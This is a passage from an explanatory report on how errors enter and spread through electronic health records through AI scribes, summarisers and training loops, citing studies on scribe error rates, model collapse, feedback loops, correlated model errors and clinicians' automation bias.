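The evidence on patient records is more mixed. In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the records unaltered and put false assumptions in the questions. For example, they asked for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium passed a certain level, when the only dose came an hour before. GPT-5.4 correctly reported that the record had no answer in 55.8% of such cases, compared with 28.5% for the older GPT-4.1. Accuracy on ordinary questions also roughly doubled, from 37.7% to 78.3%, so the gain may come more from better database searching than from greater suspicion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 62.5% of ordinary questions correctly but spotted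 only 26.3% of the false assumptions. Training on questions with false assumptions raised one 14-billion-parameter model's detection rate from 5.9% to 62.6%.

Some newer models are also better at correcting their own wrong diagnoses when they get more information. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong first diagnoses and Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80b corrected one of 14. The correction rate across all the models was 34.4%. But in *Cancer-Myth*, no model, including GPT-5, corrected more than 43% of the false assumptions in patients' questions about cancer.

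None of this shows that newer models challenge a false entry in a chart. In the study that comes closest to testing this, by Liu and colleagues, the better summarisers repeated more of the planted conditions. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a model can use its medical knowledge to keep to the right answer in an exam question, but when summarising a chart it has little reason to leave out a plausible condition that a doctor appears to have suggested. Liu and colleagues ran only open models on their own computers, as the MIMIC data agreement required, so it is unknown how the leading commercial models would behave on the same charts.

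### How a read error differs from a learned one

An error that a model reads in a chart affects that patient, whereas an error in the model's parameters can appear in the output for any patient whose chart resembles the training records that contained it. The two can look identical in a summary. Someone who suspects an error can tell them apart by removing the entry from a copy of the chart and having the model summarise it again, several times because the wording varies from run to run. If the error disappears, it came from the chart. Liu and colleagues used the same logic with their control charts, and hospitals can adapt it to audit a model by deliberately planting errors.

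If the error is in the patient's chart, hospital staff can also investigate it without the vendor's help. They can search the chart for the entry, find the earliest note that contains it and check it against scans, test results or the patient's own account.

Software can do some of this checking. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) describes a system that compares clinical notes with the record's tables of results and drugs, though its tests used a small number of notes. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), models that checked the notes alone reliably found mistakes contained in a single sentence but struggled when the mistake depended on the order of events, so they are likely to miss copied text that has gone out of date. They also flagged correct template text as wrong.

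Correcting a chart stops a model from reading the error only if the correction reaches every copy. In the record with the false embolism, the old entries stayed beside the emergency physician's correction, so a model given that chart would have to choose between them. Some chart errors are so common that, like errors learned in training, they affect many patients. Most penicillin allergy labels are false, so an assistant that repeats them will be wrong about a large number of patients, and each label has to be corrected separately. If a hospital later trains a model on notes containing those repeated labels, the model may learn the errors, and correcting the charts will no longer be enough.

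## What happens when machine-written notes become training data?

Software now writes part of the medical record, so the notes available for training future models include text that earlier models wrote. This creates a feedback loop, in which one model's output later trains or informs another. If the output contains mistakes, the next model can learn them as though clinicians had made them.

### How much do machines write?

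In January 2026 NHS England urged health providers to adopt AI scribes and published a list of the first 19 suppliers to certify that they met its core requirements (Healthwatch North Yorkshire, *AI in NHS care*, 2026). By late August, clinicians in England were using 27 different scribes (The Next Web, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). About 40% of UK general practitioners say they have used one (Usher Institute, *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences*). In the United States, 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in clinical use in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to introduce it soon, according to figures cited in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026).

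These figures count products, users and hospitals, so they do not show what share of the record's text comes from machines. Patients can't help much with the estimate. In an April 2026 YouGov poll of 4,039 adults, 2,795 had had an appointment in the past year, and nearly 90% of those were not aware of a scribe being used. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), which reports the poll, notes that their clinicians either had no scribe or did not mention it.

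### How often do AI scribes make mistakes?

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The consultations were recordings of UK doctors with actors as patients, US outpatient visits, and scenarios that the team wrote. The scribes produced 565 notes. An AI model searched each note twelve times for possible errors, and two others tried to refute every error it rated important. A third settled disagreements. This left 618 confirmed findings, and 177 of the notes (31.3%) had at least one.

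The scribes had no patient record to work from. In many clinics the record would have supplied the patient's name, sex and the date of the visit. If invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The result also depends on how strictly the checkers judged. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instructions with lenient ones for a fifth of the notes, the share of suspected errors that the checkers confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of those notes contained an error, depending on the standard. Two clinicians who reviewed samples of the findings agreed with 32 of 33, but they also considered all 13 rejected findings they saw to be real errors. The clinicians may have tended to accept whatever the researchers showed them, or the strict standard may have excluded many real errors.

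For training, the more important result is that the errors follow patterns. The table shows the six largest groups of errors. Its columns can't be used to rank the products, because Scribe A wrote two notes for each consultation while the others wrote one, and the same mistake could be counted more than once.

| Type of error | Scribe A | Scribe B | Scribe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and drugs | 19 | 40 | 52 |
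| Invented name or sex | 10 | 45 | 38 |
| Diagnosis missing from the note | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yesterday" and similar words turned into invented dates | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Telephone history written up as a physical examination | 0 | 11 | 31 |
| Planned test recorded as done | 4 | 15 | 13 |

Only Scribe A left out diagnoses the clinician had stated, and it did so in 22 consultations. In one, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained the advice and no diagnosis. On a telephone call, a clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not, yet Scribe C's note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. These errors are systematic, like those templates produce, but a scribe can repeat them in every clinic that buys it.

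Other mistakes look more like mishearing. One scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an allergy tablet. Another recorded half the paracetamol dose the clinician had given. The Next Web describes a patient in England whose letter reported demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, because the scribe had left the word "null" out of the test result.

Ontario's auditor general also found that AI scribes recommended by the provincial government regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and invented information. The audit reviewed tests on two simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

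This evidence doesn't show that AI scribes are less accurate than clinicians, and Healthwatch England considers the question open. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's comparison of notes on the same visits, in which reviewers found invented statements in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The Portland audit's rate for residents' notes was higher still, but its reviewer used a different standard. Fox and colleagues also examined drafts that no clinician had corrected. It is uncertain how many errors clinicians catch before signing, though patients told Healthwatch England of several that clinicians had missed.

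### Four rounds of training on machine-written text

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when models train on text or images that earlier models produced. He and colleagues tested it on medical data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC and had it write the same number of new reports. They then trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 on only the new reports and had it write the next set. They did this four times. Because each round started from the same original model, any decline came from the training text, not from repeated training of one model.

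The human reports used 12,078 different words, and the last set of machine-written ones used about 200. The final reports that the researchers sampled no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures, but still mentioned common findings such as pneumonia.

The team repeated the experiment on 790 hospital notes from several specialties. The table uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the model's average penalty per token, so a perplexity of 17 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens.

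| Text | Different words | Different medical terms | Model's perplexity on human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human notes | 18,970 | 656 | 17 |
| Machine-written, round 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 81 |
| Machine-written, round 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 214 |
| Machine-written, round 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440 |
| Machine-written, round 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 787 |

Medical terms fell by 29% in the first round, while the total vocabulary hardly changed. A hospital that tracked only vocabulary size would have noticed the problem late, and the measure could even have been misleading. When the researchers used Qwen3-8B, a larger model, on 1,000 glaucoma records from Beijing, the vocabulary more than tripled over the four rounds because irrelevant words appeared, while terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common.

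Rare findings disappear partly because of how the software picks words. For the X-ray reports, He and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens. If 2% of the training reports mention a finding, and mentioning it is treated as a single yes-or-no choice, the temperature formula gives a share of about 0.4% after one round and 0.04% after two. The share keeps falling because each new model learns from reports in which the finding is rarer than before.

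### False reassurance from X-ray reports

A model that writes reports without any data from a patient has nothing to keep those reports accurate. He and colleagues therefore also tested R2GenGPT, which writes reports from X-rays. Every generation trained on the same 9,781 real images, but after the first generation, all the reports paired with those images were written by the previous generation's model.

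The reports still became repetitive, with the share of distinct reports falling from 96.2% at the start to 0.9% by the fourth round. The share that gave false reassurance, stating no acute findings when the image showed a serious one, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The 40.3% is probably a share of all reports, because the last model described about 95% of the images as normal. If so, the rate among patients with a serious finding would be much higher.

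Detection of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) fell from 83% to almost zero. The results for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) are contradictory. The paper reports in one place that detection fell from 82% to 30%, and in another that the final model reported a pneumothorax in 95.2% of images. The 95.2% figure may include reports of no pneumothorax, since the model classified the same percentage of images as normal. The paper also gives the fall in its overall safety score as both 55% and 70%. These inconsistencies make individual figures less reliable, but they do not affect the direction of the results.

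The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%. Most of the harm came from findings the model left out, which readers are less likely to notice than a strange statement.

Two physicians also edited 100 machine-written discharge summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which round each came from. Four models had each written one summary for each of 25 patients.

| Model trained on | Text that physicians changed | Original text that they kept |
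|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| Output of the first model | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| Output of the second and third models | 87.6% on average | Under 22% |

The first model was already poor, since physicians changed more than half of what it wrote. A stronger model would start out better and might decline more slowly. The experiment does not show how a current commercial model would behave.

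### Would a hospital train on machine-written notes alone?

Hospitals are unlikely to discard their human notes and train only on machine-written ones, and He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may be more gradual in practice than in their experiment. They tested three remedies, using GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports in each round. The first was to mix in human reports, and the second was to generate more machine-written reports, up to 25,000 by the last round. The third was to filter the reports, keeping the machine-written ones that most resembled human ones and favouring the more unusual human reports so that rare cases would survive.

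| Training reports in each round | Perplexity on human reports after four rounds |
|---|---|
| All machine-written, 5,000 | 211.5 |
| All machine-written, rising to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% human | 8.2 |
| 25% human, with filter | 8.1 |
| 50% human | 6.8 |
| 75% human | 6.2 |

The starting value was about 5.4, so even 25% human reports prevented most of the rise. Generating more machine-written text did not help, but it may not have worsened the result, because the standard deviation of the 211.5 figure was almost as large as the figure itself.

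The mixture did less to improve the models' own writing. With 25% human reports and no filter, the final reports used only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 used with no human reports. The filter raised this to 93, still far below the thousands in the human reports. A model can therefore predict real reports fairly well and still write formulaic ones. He and colleagues conclude that at least half to three-quarters of the training data may need to be human-written, though they do not know whether this applies to other kinds of notes. A hospital could check its share of human-written text only if its records marked machine-written text, which is one reason the team wants such text permanently labeled.

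Scribes also receive new information from each consultation, whereas GPT-2 in the experiment wrote its X-ray reports from a single opening word and could add nothing new about any patient. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, studied a case closer to ordinary use, in which three small models reworded 4.6 million MIMIC notes. Models trained and tested on the reworded notes predicted deaths and readmissions about as well as those trained and tested on the originals. They did 4% to 10% worse at assigning detailed diagnosis codes, because the rewording had dropped details. One rewording model kept only 59% of the facts in the original notes. Even so, adding reworded notes to the human ones helped a model recognise rare codes.

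The difference is that each note was reworded only once, from a human note. One round of machine writing from a good source loses detail, while repeated rounds without such a source destroy most of the content. Real records are probably closer to the first case, but a real source does not always prevent collapse. In the X-ray experiment, collapse occurred even though R2GenGPT was given a real image every time. Its software also searched for the most likely wording instead of sampling, which would have sped up the loss of variety.

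Human-written notes may also become a smaller part of the training data as more clinicians use AI scribes. NYUTron's notes all dated from before 2021, when few doctors had such tools. If a model were trained today on the same hospitals' most recent notes, its training data could include many written by machine.

### When the loop makes an error more common

Collapse concerns the loss of rare material. A recurring error can grow or shrink in a mixture that shows no sign of collapse. Suppose that each new training set is half human notes and half output from the previous model, and that clinicians make a certain error in a share *h* of the notes where it could occur. If a share *s* of the current training set contains the error, and the software samples at a temperature of 0.5, the share in the next training set is

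½*h* + ½ × *s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

The fraction at the end is the temperature formula for two options. The table starts from a training set of human notes only.

| Training set | Clinicians make the error in 60% of notes | Clinicians make the error in 40% of notes | 60% at the start, then machine-written notes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Round 1 | 64.6% | 35.4% | 69.2% |
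| Round 2 | 68.5% | 31.5% | 83.5% |
| Round 3 | 71.2% | 28.8% | 96.2% |
| Round 4 | 73.0% | 27.0% | 99.8% |
| Long run | 75% | 25% | 100% |

An error that most clinicians make becomes more common, and one that a minority make becomes rarer. Human notes keep the common error from reaching 100% and the rarer one from disappearing. If clinicians make an error in 60% of their notes and half of each training set is machine-written, the model eventually makes the error in 90% of its own notes, and the share of training notes containing it levels off at 75%. If only a quarter of each training set is machine-written, that share levels off at 64%. At a temperature of 1, the model reproduces the share it learned, so the share stays at 60%. If the software always picks the most likely entry, the share jumps to 80% after one round and stays there.

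If clinicians corrected the error in half of the machine-written notes that contained it, the 60% share would fall to 36%. But clinicians who write "basilar" themselves are unlikely to correct it in a draft, so review is least effective against the errors that the loop amplifies most.

The calculation assumes that all charts are alike and that the consultation does not determine the entry, so it applies better to spellings, stock phrases and default "normal" findings than to a drug that the patient names aloud. The figures would also differ between clinics if the model could recognise a clinic's style.

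Taori and Hashimoto prove a general limit on this kind of growth. Suppose that people supply *m* new examples in each round and a model supplies *k*. Let δ be the most by which a model's output can exceed its training data in the bias of interest, such as the share of notes with an error. However many rounds take place, the bias in the model's output exceeds that in the human data by at most

δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

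With equal numbers of human and model examples, the limit is twice δ. In the illustration, the model's error rate is at most about 15 percentage points above that of its training set, so the limit is 30 points, the gap between 90% and 60%. With 80% model examples, the limit would be five times δ. The proof assumes that δ does not grow with the dataset and that the model never changes which cases arise.

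### Better accuracy with more bias

In one of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, a model learned to label small pictures, half of which showed dogs. The researchers started with 50,000 correctly labelled pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds, retraining the model from scratch each time. The model labelled some of the new pictures itself. When it labelled 80% of them, the share it called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points over the experiment, and its accuracy improved by 1.6%. When it labelled half, the share rose by 0.3 points and its accuracy improved by 2.4%. Accuracy improved because the model had ten times as many pictures to learn from by the end.

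The bias was small here, but a retrained model can be more accurate on average than the one it replaces and still be more biased towards a particular mistake. A hospital that compared only average accuracy would approve such an update.

The bias grew much more in photographs of activities such as cooking. In the activities the team studied, human labellers had marked about 70% of the subjects as female. The first model labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models labelled most of the new photographs and 95% when they labelled half. The share labelled male also grew in activities where human labellers had marked most subjects as male.

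For text, the outcome depended on how the model chose its words. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences and counted the quotation marks, which were common in its repetitive output. After 13 rounds of the loop, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when GPT-2 sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most likely text. A developer who has a model choose the most likely wording to make clinical notes consistent would therefore also make the loop less stable.

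### When clinicians act on a model's mistake

A feedback loop can also form without any machine-written text. Models that predict risk learn from patients' outcomes, which may depend on an earlier model's predictions. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an intensive care model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. If the doctors trust the prediction and move the patient from treatment to palliative care, the patient may die as a result. The record then shows a death, and the next model is trained as if the prediction had been right.

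The team simulated this with about 31,000 intensive care stays from MIMIC, using models that predicted death within 48 hours. If a model had flagged a patient who survived, the simulation changed the record to a death with probability *p*, which combines the doctors' trust in the model with the chance that following it causes the death. The team mostly set *p* to 1, the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death. They updated the models on each year's data and tested them on the next year's.

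Performance fell over the years, fastest for the largest networks when the model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. Large networks are better at fitting the false labels. Simple networks did worse with clean labels but were less affected by false ones. Testing the models against the recorded outcomes would not have revealed the decline, because those outcomes contained the same errors.

Software was also poor at finding the false labels afterwards. Adam and colleagues tried methods designed to identify mislabelled examples, but on a set of credit records, none did better than chance at finding labels that the model had changed. Such labels are hard to spot because they match the model's own predictions. Leaving every patient whom the model had flagged out of later training worked best, although this cruder remedy discards correct predictions too. Keeping all the older records also helped.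 On a set of income records, frequent updates did little harm when the original data stayed in the training set, but made the model clearly worse when each update dropped the oldest data.

Doctors in a real hospital do not follow every prediction a model makes. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to warn staff when a patient on a medical ward may deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians disagreed with 34 of them, and those who agreed with an alert were more likely to act on it.

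Colacci and colleagues were also worried about a different kind of false label. If an alert is correct and the doctors save the patient, the record shows no deterioration, so the alert looks like a mistake in the next model's training data. Using rates informed by the survey and a chart review, they estimated that this would lower the model's risk-ranking score by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses add up if the hospital retrains repeatedly. Leaving out patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate reduced the problem in their simulations.

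The Toronto estimate is much milder than the worst case in the earlier simulation, partly because it concerns correct alerts and partly because clinicians often used their own judgement. Clinicians have less reason to do so with a scribe's draft, because an alert requires them to decide what to do, whereas a plausible sentence in a note enters the record unless somebody notices that it is wrong.

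## Do errors spread faster and further through a model than through people?

Akinlade, the psychiatrist who objects to phrases such as "patient claims multiple identities", expects AI to learn clinicians' doubts from patient records and pass them on. According to Akinlade, the harm would spread "faster, more widely, and in ways that are increasingly difficult to contest". The article gives no measurements, and each part of the claim could be true without the others. An error might spread quickly but stay within one hospital, or reach hundreds of hospitals but be easy to spot. If different hospitals end up with the same error, a second opinion is less likely to expose it.

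### Speed

An AI scribe can put the same mistake into many people's charts within weeks, whereas the false embolism took almost ten years to spread through one man's chart. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a heart clinic that uses Epic's scribe, cites a roll-out in which scribes assisted more than 300,000 visits in ten weeks. If a scribe made a mistake once in a thousand visits and nobody removed it, the mistake would enter about 300 charts in that time.

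Clinicians who made the same mistake equally often would also produce 300 wrong charts, so volume alone does not show that errors spread faster through software. A new mistake can spread faster through software, though, because a faulty update to the scribe can change notes on the same day at every clinic that uses it, while a bad habit has to pass from one clinician to another. The difference is smaller when clinicians share a template, since one careless edit to it can also alter thousands of notes. Nobody appears to have measured how the two speeds compare.

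A draft can spread an error only if somebody uses it. At a large New York health system, 75 healthcare professionals used 19.4% of the replies to patients that AI drafted for them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). AI scribes probably produce fewer unused drafts, because most visits need a note.

Once a wrong draft enters the record, it can affect the patient's care without any further mistake. In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025) reviewed his records for Fortune magazine in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. The diagnosis came from a summary labelled as written by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary described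 chest pain and probable angina, and listed type 2 diabetes and several drugs with their doses. It gave the hospital as "Health Hospital", on Care Road in "Health City".

NHS spokesperson Matthew Noble told Fortune that a member of staff had spotted the mistake but became distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. He called it a one-off human error. The false summary is well documented, but its link to the screening invitation is only presumed. A person could also have saved the wrong file, but would be very unlikely to turn tonsillitis into diabetes and heart disease without mixing up two patients. The error was discovered because a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a blood test the day after the man opened the letter.

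### One model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic's sepsis alert is the best precedent for a weak model with a wide reach. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the alert in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It scored 0.63 at ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's own figure was much higher. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the alert missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study. A later University of Michigan page, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that more than half of US hospitals use it.

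The alert's scores in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The alert was not a language model repeating a false entry, but one suspected weakness resembles an inherited error. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the alert did poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a clue. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the alert could be repeating their own suspicion back to them.

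Other health software has failed on a similar scale. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) cites a fault in England's breast screening system that affected 122,000 women. It also cites errors that affected 270,000 people in how software matched medical codes for QRisk2, which calculates heart attack and stroke risk.

Language models are starting to reach many hospitals. Chelsea and Westminster Hospitals in London have used one to draft discharge summaries since August 2025, and a national roll-out is planned, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*. Two doctors' organisations have asked for more evidence that the tool is safe. In the United States, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary tool, built into the electronic health record, that is spreading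 nationally. Ten physicians gave mostly positive feedback on it, but one summary changed the severity of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe".

The AI scribe market is less concentrated, at least in England, where clinicians use 27 products. Different products can still make the same mistake. For example, two of the three that Fox and colleagues audited recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. Human errors can also be nationwide. Millions of false penicillin allergy labels built up without a shared model, but over decades and one patient at a time.

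### Can a vendor correct an error for everyone at once?

Defenders of AI can argue that a model's wide reach also makes its errors easier to fix. A hospital that wants to change a bad habit has to persuade each clinician, and doctors' notes still reflect billing rules that Medicare has mostly dropped. A vendor could retrain one model and improve every customer's notes.

The sepsis alert partly supports this. In November 2022, Epic released a second version that learns from each hospital's own data, whereas the first had fixed settings. Wong and colleagues compared the two on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits in four US health systems, setting each version to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

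| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Score for ranking patients by risk, across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better on every measure at every site. But in August 2025, nearly three years after its release, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, had moved to the second.

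Each of the four health systems also trained its own copy of the second version on its own patients before using it. The score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a warning level that suited one hospital would have missed many patients at another. Even this better version required staff to check 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

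A vendor that runs a language model on its own servers could replace it for all customers in a day, much faster than the sepsis update. But notes that the old model had already written would stay in patients' charts, where clinicians could copy them and other models could read them.

### Two clinicians with the same model

Suppose two clinicians each get 5% of cases wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Both are wrong in 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of cases. A patient who gets a wrong answer from the first has a 95% chance of getting a right one from the second.

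Suppose two clinicians rely on the same model, which is wrong in a share *m* of cases. Each independently corrects a share *c* of the model's mistakes and adds none. Each clinician is then wrong in *m*(1 − *c*) of cases, and both are wrong in *m*(1 − *c*)².

| Situation | One clinician wrong | Both wrong | Second wrong if the first was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each wrong in 5% of cases | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
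| Model wrong in 5%, clinicians notice nothing | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Model wrong in 5%, each notices half | 2.5% | 1.25% | 50% |
| Model wrong in 5%, each notices 80% | 1% | 0.2% | 20% |
| Model wrong in 1%, clinicians notice nothing | 1% | 1% | 100% |

In the last row, each clinician makes one-fifth as many mistakes as before, but a second opinion fails in four times as many cases. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove a related result: employers who screen job applicants with a shared algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one of them would be alone.

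The example overstates the loss in two ways. Many patients see only one clinician about a problem, and they would benefit from the better model. Clinicians are also less independent than the first row assumes, because a second doctor usually reads the first one's notes and may copy from them. The true rate without AI is therefore above 0.25%, but nobody seems to have measured the rate with and without a shared model.

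Buying models from different vendors protects against shared errors less than it might seem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

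Jo (2026) objects in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such findings depend on what counts as independent and on which models and questions the researchers include. People would probably also choose some tempting wrong options more often than chance. Kim and colleagues did not compare agreement between models with agreement between people, and they did not test the models on clinical notes.

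Shared training data may matter more than a shared model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably gave more similar outcomes to the same individuals. Building them on the same base model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it. By this logic, two vendors that both fine-tuned on MIMIC could repeat the same habits from its Boston records even if their models had nothing else in common.

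### Do clinicians notice the errors?

In the example, each clinician would have to notice about 78% of the model's mistakes for the pair to do as well as two independent clinicians. Evidence from dictation software suggests this is possible. *For the record* cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost 88%.

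Studies of AI advice are less encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct in order to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
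|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If clinicians noticed 45.5% of the mistakes in the example, both would be wrong in about 1.5% of cases, six times the rate for independent clinicians. If they noticed only 19.8%, both would be wrong in about 3.2%. But rating a mammogram is harder for clinicians than checking a note against a conversation they have just had, and the suggestions came from the researchers, not from a working product.

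Physicians trained to use AI still reasoned less accurately when its advice contained errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician adds that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger.

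Lahore University of Management Sciences has registered a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with a start date of January 2026. It tests whether colour-coded confidence signals make physicians less likely to accept wrong advice.

Both experiments concerned advice on a diagnosis. There is less evidence on drafts, which clinicians have to edit and sign. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI checker to count errors in drafted replies to patients. The drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, against a comparison figure of 0.69, so clinicians avoided many of the bad ones. The errors in the drafts they used were more often subtle, such as failing to tell a patient when to seek urgent help.

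Errors also depend on how clinicians edit a model's drafts. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model how to change its draft took the doctors less effort than editing it themselves, but it introduced errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK general practitioners who used AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes. Forty-one percent corrected nearly every note, and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer.

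Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements. But Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that omissions should be the hardest errors to spot, because a missing symptom leaves no trace on the page.

The software that checks notes does have this weakness. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error, then asked AI checkers to score both notes in each pair against the transcript of the consultation. Eight checker designs gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would do so half of the time. In ordinary use, a checker has no perfect copy for comparison, and none of the eight reliably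 flagged notes with omissions more often than complete ones.

Rewording the instructions did not help much. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better. The best version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A checker can also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because the judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

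### Are clinicians' own notes any better?

If a model's notes contain fewer errors than the average clinician's, using the model widely could reduce the total number of errors, even though the remaining errors would be more alike. Researchers have compared error rates in notes by models and clinicians, with mixed results.

AI scribes wrote worse notes than people in the most direct comparison. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the University of Washington gave five standard primary care consultations to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers, and 30 people rated the notes, according to HealthDay (2026). UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the AI notes scored lower, especially for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. However, the human note takers knew they were in a study and may have taken more care than a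 doctor at the end of a busy clinic.

Clinicians' ordinary notes can be poor by a strict standard. Fox and colleagues used AI to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts, some of which a good short note could leave out.

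*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which readers rated X-ray reports by AI and by radiologists similarly. They accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists', and judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' had missed a finding.

Models and physicians can make different kinds of error even when their totals are similar. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared 70 pairs of consent texts for cancer drugs, one by a model and one by a physician. Invented statements appeared in 27.1% of the model's texts and in none of the physicians'. The physicians left something out more often (20.0% compared with 8.6%), although that difference could be due to chance.

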